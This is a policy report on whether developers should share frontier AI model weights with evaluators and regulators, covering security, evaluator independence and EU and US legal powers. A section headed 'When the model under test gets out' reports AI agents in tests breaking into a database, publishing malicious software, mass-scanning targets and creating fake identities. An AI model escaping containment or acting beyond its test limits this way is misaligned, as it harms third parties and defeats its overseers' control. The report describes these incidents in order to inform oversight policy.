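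Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended protection at SL2 to SL4, depending on the dangerous ability. These levels are targets, so outsiders can't tell from them what protection the company has achieved. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some developers have made no public security commitments.

RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers know-how such as training techniques, which is harder to contain than weights. It suggests that most leading developers may already take the measures for its lower security levels, but that the top two levels might require government support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that developers face threats from states that no company can counter alone. The leaders interviewed for it ranked a national strategy for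 deterring such theft as the top priority. Several of the authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

A government institute might be better placed than a company to protect weights at these top levels. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers lack governments' classified information about threats. A government institute could presumably get that information and might use existing guarded buildings. A private evaluator or a new international agency would initially have neither the information nor the buildings.

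### Breaches of bodies that held other people's secrets

Governments and international bodies have a mixed record of protecting confidential material. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. They took documents about covid-19 vaccines, including some that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval. Some of the documents appeared online the following month, and the agency reported that the thieves had altered emails in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. Thieves might target a model's weights for similar reasons, to get the developer's secrets or to damage the regulator's reputation. However, a thief with the weights and enough computers could run the model, whereas someone with the vaccine documents would still need a factory to make the vaccine.

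Intruders breached the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in January 2024. They used a remote-access product made by Ivanti to get into the agency's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where companies had filed surveys of their dangerous chemicals and plans for protecting them. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to deal with flaws in the Ivanti product. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken any data. It had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of their reach, but it still warned companies that the intruders might have seen their submissions.

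Encryption would give similar protection to weights in storage, but less during an evaluation, because an ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The chemical security programme's legal authority had also lapsed the previous July, so the archive was still a target six months after the work that required it had stopped. Before receiving weights, institutes should therefore set a date for deleting them.

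In 2025, it emerged that intruders had been reading email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks. The OCC told Congress that the messages contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had had access since 2023, and that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by sending the regulator less information electronically. Evaluators wouldn't email model weights, but they do email each other about passwords, test schedules and weaknesses they have found. A breach at an AI institute could likewise make developers less willing to cooperate, even if no weights were stolen.

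The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) faced a more direct attack in April 2018. Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers in The Hague with a hired car parked beside the organisation's headquarters. The boot held equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. According to the Dutch government, the four had also planned to travel to a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. The attempt failed because the host country's intelligence service was watching. An international AI agency would need a host with similar skills, and its member states would have to trust that host not to spy on the agency.

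In 2012, hackers published the contact details of experts who worked with the IAEA. The agency said the details came from an old server that it had already shut down. The loss was minor, but it illustrates RAND's warning about forgotten extra copies.

None of these bodies held anything like model weights, and most of the stolen material was small. A file of several terabytes is harder to steal unnoticed, though not impossible. In 2026, thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

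These cases show that capable attackers target regulators and inspectors to steal what others have entrusted to them. They do not show that institutes are easier to steal from than developers, because nobody knows how many attempts failed, and technology companies also suffer serious breaches. They are also not evidence for the 3% in the calculation, which could be too high or too low.

The Mercor theft also helped a small group of outsiders gain access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their existing access and guessed the model's online location from information from the Mercor breach. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reports that the company was investigating access through a partner's systems and had found no sign that its own systems were affected. The outsiders could use the model, but neither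 account mentions theft of weights. The incident is good evidence that partners give outsiders more ways to reach a model, even when the partners have only query access.

### When the model under test gets out

Several incidents in 2026 showed that test environments were less isolated than their operators believed. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes three that Anthropic disclosed in July. One model entered a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

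*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to the code-sharing website GitHub during a July test by the British government's AI Security Institute.

None of the reports says that weights leaked. An AI agent usually runs on one machine and sends requests to a separate server that holds the weights, so the agent can reach the internet while its weights stay on that server. The incidents matter because skilled people wrongly thought they had closed a connection. If a custodian made the same mistake on the server with the weights, a thief could use that connection to steal them.

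A model that is good at hacking also makes its own storage harder to secure. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, quotes an American official on an authorised test in which the model found vulnerabilities in classified networks. The test presumably helped the government fix them, but an institute cannot assume that a classified network is free of flaws that the model it stores could find. Gekker and colleagues' interviewees ranked the study of AI systems attacking their own hosts among the ten most cost-effective security priorities. A custodian could reduce this danger by running agents on machines without administrative access to the weight server.

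### Evaluators, insiders and staff from rival states

METR has published an account of its precautions, current as of February 2026. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on a test can see an unreleased model's answers, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation. New employees practise answering awkward questions about what they are testing. METR also warns staff about small slips, such as naming a developer in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or betting on public forecasts about a model they have seen.

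METR also runs background checks on the people it hires, requires secure login devices and approved computers, and monitors its systems for unusual activity. With these and other measures, it obtained a SOC 2 Type I report, for which an outside auditor assesses the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time. For a Type II report, the auditor would also assess whether the controls had worked over several months.

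These measures are sensible for an evaluator that mostly queries models on developers' servers, but they would not be enough for one that holds the weights of the most dangerous models. METR's account does not mention an isolated building for weights or hardware limits on outgoing data, both of which RAND would expect at SL4 or above. METR does not need either for the access it usually has, but a government should not treat a good record with query access as proof that an evaluator can guard weights.

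RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a major source of risk but disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted the number in the low tens. If 20 people at an institute can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of deciding to steal them, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 2%. If copying requires two people, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.02%, assuming they decide independently.

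That condition fails when a foreign government directs several of them. RAND lists bribery, extortion and getting someone hired among the ways to steal weights. The last would be easy at an international agency, because its members would expect it to employ their citizens. Background checks would be less useful, since the host might not see an applicant's records at home or might not trust them. Even an honest inspector could face threats against relatives.

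An agency could reduce the danger by requiring approval from people of different nationalities, preferably from states that do not trust each other, so that two officials from the same government could not copy a file by themselves. This rule would not stop an inspector from remembering something useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that know-how can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and the experts they consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every level. A host would therefore have reason to limit what foreign inspectors see as well as what they can copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure, which would at least stop either side from removing the weights alone.

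### Whether a small, isolated site would be safer

A verifier has a large security advantage over a developer because it has no customers. RAND assumes that a commercial model must be available online almost all the time, which makes it hard to isolate. An institute could keep the weights in one locked room, on machines with no internet connection, and let a few dozen people use them. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, so this arrangement is practical for at least some models.

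Isolation also allows much stricter limits on outgoing data. Suppose the only cable out of the room carries 1,000 bytes a second. A file of 2.8 terabytes, the estimated size of Kimi K3, would take about 89 years to leave, while a megabyte of test answers would take 17 minutes. RAND's experts disagreed about whether limits like this are effective and whether they would interfere with legitimate work. The second concern is much weaker for an institute, which does not have to answer millions of customers through the connection as a company would.

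The limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Attackers can also reach machines that have no internet connection. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably got into the plant on a portable drive. An isolated site still needs software updates, replacement parts and new models, and each delivery gives attackers an opportunity. Researchers also lose time if they cannot download a tool or consult the developer's engineers during a test.

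Evaluating a model at the developer's site would avoid the need for a second site holding the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls this the preferred format but says it is not feasible at present. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national American programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings to make the highest level of protection achievable. If a government paid for such facilities, it could ask developers to give evaluators a room inside them. The evaluators would then have the protection of an isolated site without creating another copy of the weights.

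Even an institute with excellent security cannot lower the total risk of theft by holding a copy, unless that copy replaces a less secure one. In the earlier example, adding a site with a 1% risk would raise the total from 5% to about 6%. However, a developer could withdraw an old model from sale, leave a copy with the isolated institute for future investigations, and delete its own. The risk for that model would then fall from 5% to 1%, as long as the developer really had deleted every other copy.

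## Trust in the verifier: independence, publication rights and misuse

People who cannot see a verifier's evidence need a reason to believe its findings, even if it keeps every file secure. The verifier has to be competent enough to find a serious fault, independent enough of the developer to want to find one, and free to report it. It also has to use what it learns only for the agreed check.

A verifier can have some of these qualities without the others. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily helped with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons. Few organisations are more competent to run such tests, but each company was judging a competitor. The o3 result is easier to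 believe than the other two because Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent it. A government agency might be competent and independent of the developer, yet use the model for its own operations.

### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like access", as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls it. According to NDTV, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

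NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. CNA instead reports that Anthropic may remove customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details from METR's reports. A reviewer who has seen a fact but cannot publish it can still take it into account. But if METR cannot see the architecture at all, it may struggle to judge, for example, how much of a model's reasoning happens outside the written text that monitors read.

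Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the removed material. Other evaluators have less freedom under the three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
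| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. It makes sense to check a report on biological weapons before publication, because the report could help someone make one. But a developer that has the right to approve a report can also block it because it is embarrassing, and readers would not know.

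METR's November report on how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research did not test the October terms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, said the work had begun well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the evidence could help competitors, does not obviously fit the narrower categories announced in October. The next dispute over a redaction should show how narrow those categories are in practice.

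### Who controls the report

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as recently as October 5, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. One person said Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by October 8.

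Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions and chosen what to publish. Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. But Reuters had seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Both accounts could be true, because a company can have considerable influence over a report by withholding consent for confidential details, even if it does not approve every sentence.

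The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One person told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. Either measure could protect secrets, but employees may speak less openly in front of a company observer. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

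A developer can also influence a report without formal control over it. In response to OpenAI's comments, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their drafting and redaction decisions.

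METR was similarly candid about its risk assessment of four companies earlier in the year. It sent them a draft a week before publication as notice, without asking for their approval. But it sometimes left out an unflattering claim, and it did not always mention that supporting details were missing. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with companies. A verifier that needs companies to invite it back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody threatens it.

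### Money and the Accenture dispute

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. METR (2025) mentions an earlier standard for third-party evaluations in general, AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency and to which METR staff contributed.

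Accenture has a lot to lose from a bad relationship with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

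On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they argued that developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Accenture fails the second condition because it has other significant business with Anthropic. It may meet the other two, since nothing published suggests that Anthropic will pay it more for a favourable verdict.

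Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks that governments or a pooled fund should pay in the long term. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which a small research group might not, and it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business. The people who write the reports may still hesitate to criticise an important partner, and readers cannot tell whether they held back.

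METR has a better claim to financial independence. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties give people who already distrust Anthropic a reason to distrust METR too, though they do not show that any of its findings were wrong.

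A pooled fund would remove Accenture's reason to please a customer, though Accenture would still have other business with Anthropic. METR would still depend on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without common standards, developers can use their control over access as leverage over what evaluators report.

### OpenAI's dismissals

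Embedded evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing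 an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that all three employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which urged it to keep working with outsiders. METR declined to comment.

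thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the matter believed the researchers. That is evidence of OpenAI's reputation more than of what happened, because the company has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in their own version.

Future reviews may suffer whichever account is true. An employee who sees a colleague lose a job after working closely with METR may say less, and the researchers said former colleagues were already afraid. OpenAI could reduce the damage by putting in writing what staff may tell evaluators and letting evaluators confirm that an employee stayed within those rules.

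### What a government could do with a model

An intelligence agency has much more use for a model that can break into computer networks than METR, a nonprofit evaluator, does. CAISI, which is part of the US government, already tests models with their safeguards removed. If it also held the weights, only the government's own rules would keep the military from using them.

Governments have kept dangerous discoveries for their own use. The US National Security Agency knew of a serious flaw in Windows for years and used it for spying without telling Microsoft. Someone stole the agency's tool and published it, and in 2017 hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A government testing a model's hacking ability on real software could face the same choice between reporting a flaw and keeping it secret whenever the model found a new one.

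A government can also exploit an inspection. In 1999, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had spent three years using United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's military. Member states had lent most of the inspectors to the UN. The Security Council replaced the inspection body later that year, and the new one employed its own staff. This made inspectors less dependent on their governments, though it could not guarantee that none would spy.

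A government could also help favoured domestic companies, because officials who have examined several developers' models may know which training methods work and could pass them on. The officials could take this knowledge to a new employer, or trade a company's shares before the public learns how good its next model is.

Exclusive access would concentrate power even without such corruption. If only a developer and its government can use a model without safeguards, it is hard for opposition parties, courts and journalists to check what the government does with it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. Publishing the weights would end this exclusive access, but it would also give criminals the model.

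Defenders of confidential sharing answer that an agreement can limit the recipient to testing. Such an agreement is useful only if somebody can detect and punish a breach. Logs and access limits like those of METR (2026) help catch a dishonest employee, but they protect much less when the head of an agency orders the misuse, because the agency controls the logs.

Keeping the weights in the developer's custody is a stronger safeguard, because the developer can watch what an agency does and cut off access. An agency with secret questions about weapons could run them in a secure enclave, where the approved test program would also prevent other uses. Under either arrangement, officials would still know about any software flaw the model found during a test, so the agreement should require them to report such flaws to the software's makers by a fixed date and have another body check that they do.

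Using several verifiers makes it harder for any one of them to hide or invent a result. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with more than one at a time. This seems clearly worthwhile for private evaluators with query access. When governments hold the weights, each additional one can check the others but could also misuse the model.

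### States without access

A developer that shares a model selectively also decides which countries benefit. Anthropic chose who received Claude Mythos Preview early, and the American and British governments have both tested Mythos models. Governments without access probably have flaws in their own systems like those the American test found, but they have to look for them with weaker tools or wait for others to report them.

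Regulators in states without access to a model are at a disadvantage. They may have to tell banks and hospitals how to prepare for a model they have never used, relying on whatever American or British testers choose to share. They cannot easily tell whether those testers have left something out for national security reasons. These states therefore have a reason to prefer published weights, which give every government the same access.

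Enclaves could narrow the gap by letting Google offer dozens of institutes the kind of test it gave Singapore's institute, without creating dozens of copies of the weights that someone might steal. However, the developer would still decide which countries to invite.

### What "passed" tells an outsider

Suppose a government announces that its institute has reviewed a model in secret and that the model passed. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely a faulty model would have been to get the same announcement. If outsiders think there is a 20% chance of a serious fault, and a sound model always passes, the chance of a fault after the announcement is

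0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

where m is the chance that a faulty model gets a public "passed". The table assumes, for illustration, that a review finds an existing fault 80% of the time.

| How the verifier and developer behave | m | Chance of a fault after "passed" |
|---|---|---|
| One review, with an honest verdict | 20% | 5% |
| The developer gets three independent reviews and announces any pass | 49% | 11% |
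| The verifier announces a pass half the time after finding a fault | 60% | 13% |
| The verifier always announces a pass | 100% | 20% |

Outsiders see the same word in every row, so they cannot tell which row applies. In the last row, the announcement gives them no information, however skilled the testers were.

The verifier can make the first row believable without publishing its evidence, by announcing the review before it starts and committing to publish a verdict by a certain date. If the date passes without a verdict, people have a reason to worry. This works only when outsiders know a review is under way. METR warns its staff that even confirming it does not have access to a model can reveal information. The rule protects developers' secrets, but it also means nobody can learn much from METR's silence.

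METR's assessment of the four companies offered them what METR calls a "silent exit option". The name suggests that a company could withdraw without public notice. If so, readers cannot know whether another company joined and left after seeing bad results. The option may have been necessary to persuade companies to take part in a pilot, but it would be a poor rule for a permanent system because the companies most likely to leave would be those with the most to hide. METR's more recent proposals call for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

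A record of unwelcome findings also builds trust in a verifier, because it shows that the verifier can report failure and that the developer cannot always prevent it. METR has publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports, including in November. thezvi notes that the November report led many readers to expect faster progress, even though some key findings were missing, and that METR's own team had not expected such a large acceleration. A verifier is less likely to have sought a finding that contradicts its own expectations.

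Most of the people who changed their minds already had some trust in METR. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal. People who share Sacks's doubts and foreign governments wary of American evaluators have less reason to rely on that judgement, but a regulator with the unredacted evidence could make its own.

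## Legal powers to make developers disclose models to regulators

A verifier that depends on a developer's invitation sees only what the developer agrees to show. A law can compel disclosure, but legal powers differ in how much access they give. The weakest lets a regulator demand information, such as test results, training records and descriptions of safeguards. A power to test also lets the regulator examine the model's behaviour, usually through query access. Some laws add a power to inspect source code. The strongest power would let a regulator take and keep a copy of the weights.

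Most laws provide only the first two. A power to inspect source code is also less useful for AI than for ordinary software, because the code that runs a language model is fairly short and what the model has learned is in the weights. An inspector could read every line of the code without finding out whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What authorities or verifiers can obtain |
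|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Information, tests, and access to source code and weights |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Introduced in September 2025, not law | The weights themselves, on request |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July 2026, under revision | Access to records, staff and systems for licensed verifiers |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety documents and incident reports |
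| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Safety documents and incident reports |
| Federal reporting duty of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Information about training, tests and security |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Nothing by legal right |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Security assessments, filings and technical assistance |

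### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission has the broadest powers now in force. Its AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the documents developers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they comply with the Act. Developers must answer, and they risk a fine if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

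*Article 92*, from the same European Commission edition, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if it has too little information to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. The office must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission may appoint outside experts and may request access to the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights.

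The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect in August and added weights to the access the Commission may request. That access may also include the machines that host the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may be as deep as the access the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also order a developer to stop logging the tests. If the developer complies, the Commission can keep its test questions secret without taking custody of the model.

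It is unclear whether "access to model weights" includes a copy. The Commission sets the technical means and conditions of access in each case, so it could try to require delivery of the weights to its own machines. Article 78 of the Act, on confidentiality, gives some support to the view that access can include a copy. It requires authorities to protect the data they obtain and delete them when they are no longer needed, which implies that authorities will hold some sensitive data. But the same article limits requests to what is strictly necessary, and a developer could argue that a copy is unnecessary if the Commission can fully inspect the model on the developer's servers.

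A developer might also argue that the Commission cannot use procedural rules to extend Article 92 to weights. This seems the weaker objection, because "further appropriate technical means" is broad. No court has ruled on either point.

Article 78 protects trade secrets, but the Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it secret. If the Commission moves towards fining a developer, it normally lets a few of that developer's outside lawyers and technical experts read the full file under secrecy terms. The file could include documents from a rival, although the Commission can withhold them in exceptional cases.

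Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert can keep information secure. The procedural rules also require it to assess the expert's independence by considering their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. For example, Accenture's business with Anthropic would count against Accenture if the Commission were choosing someone to test Claude. The Commission chooses the expert, though developers may object.

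A developer that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But neither Article 92 nor the procedural rules let officials enter a data centre and copy the weights, so a developer that prefers to pay the fine or leave the European market can withhold them.

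### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, dates the requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and others copyright and training data. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them.

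On September 11, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has not given details, but developers could deliver weights to these facilities, or officials could use the facilities to query models on the developers' servers.

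In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is legally unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Specialists cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* therefore think the Act does not apply to these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagreed, arguing that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market.

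This dispute matters for confidential sharing because a verifier can do the most good before a model is released. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but if the specialists' reading is right, a developer could refuse access to an unreleased model until it went on sale in Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Every step reported by early December was a request for information, so the Commission has yet to use its power to demand access to weights.

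### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable statute. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the bill that comes closest to compulsory custody. It would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to supply whatever the programme needed on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not sell or publish its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

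The bill has no rules on how the department should store the weights, who may use them or when it must delete them. The department oversees Los Alamos and the other nuclear weapons laboratories, which have suitable buildings, but the bill would not require it to keep the weights there. As drafted, the bill could therefore give the government a collection of leading models without first ensuring that it could protect them.

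MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but criticizes it for not requiring developers to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. The Secretary of Energy might be able to ask for disclosure earlier, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who has taken steps to start a training run. But the bill sets no deadline for developers to come forward.

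The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on private verifiers that the government would license. Its main verification duties apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needs. The verifier would report at least every six months. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

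The access provision does not mention weights. A verifier could argue that "systems" includes them, at least for inspection, but it would be harder to argue that the word gives the verifier a right to take a copy. The developer could impose security rules, as long as they were narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report.

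Two other provisions would help with problems that arise in voluntary reviews. Developers could redact the published report, but if the Attorney General considered a redaction too broad, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could review the full text and decide whether the bill allowed the redaction. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation would not count as deployment under the bill, so a developer could send weights to a verifier without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

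Under the proposal in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension would expire after 45 days, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify it. With such a power, the Secretary could stop a release because of a confidential finding, without the verifier having to persuade the public.

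Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had started from a June draft that would have had CAISI approve the verifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the July bill to committee the day it was introduced. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. In November, Trahan published a revised summary under which stronger state laws would remain, but she had not released the new text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

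Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is unclear what form AI legislation will take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, who is about to join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

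### State laws and executive action

Trahan's office names three state laws that the original bill was meant to displace, from California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must explain how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to commission an audit or give the state access to a model. New York's RAISE Act will require similar documents, with incident reports due within 72 hours.

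Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the June draft in Congress. Even a state that requires an audit would normally receive the auditor's report and not the model. The report can reveal a great deal about a company's procedures, but the state would still rely on someone else's tests.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results, who possessed the weights, and how they protected them. It did not require developers to hand over the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2026, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described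 it as an agreement to "self-police", and no regulator can enforce it in court.

The government may have stronger powers through export law. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that American officials have used export controls to decide which models companies may release publicly, which they may offer only to approved users, and which they may not release at all. He calls this a de facto licensing regime. His article is an opinion piece and does not detail the individual orders, so it is weak evidence of how systematic the practice is. If he is right, the government hardly needs a disclosure law, because a company that wants permission to release a model has a strong reason to let officials test it first.

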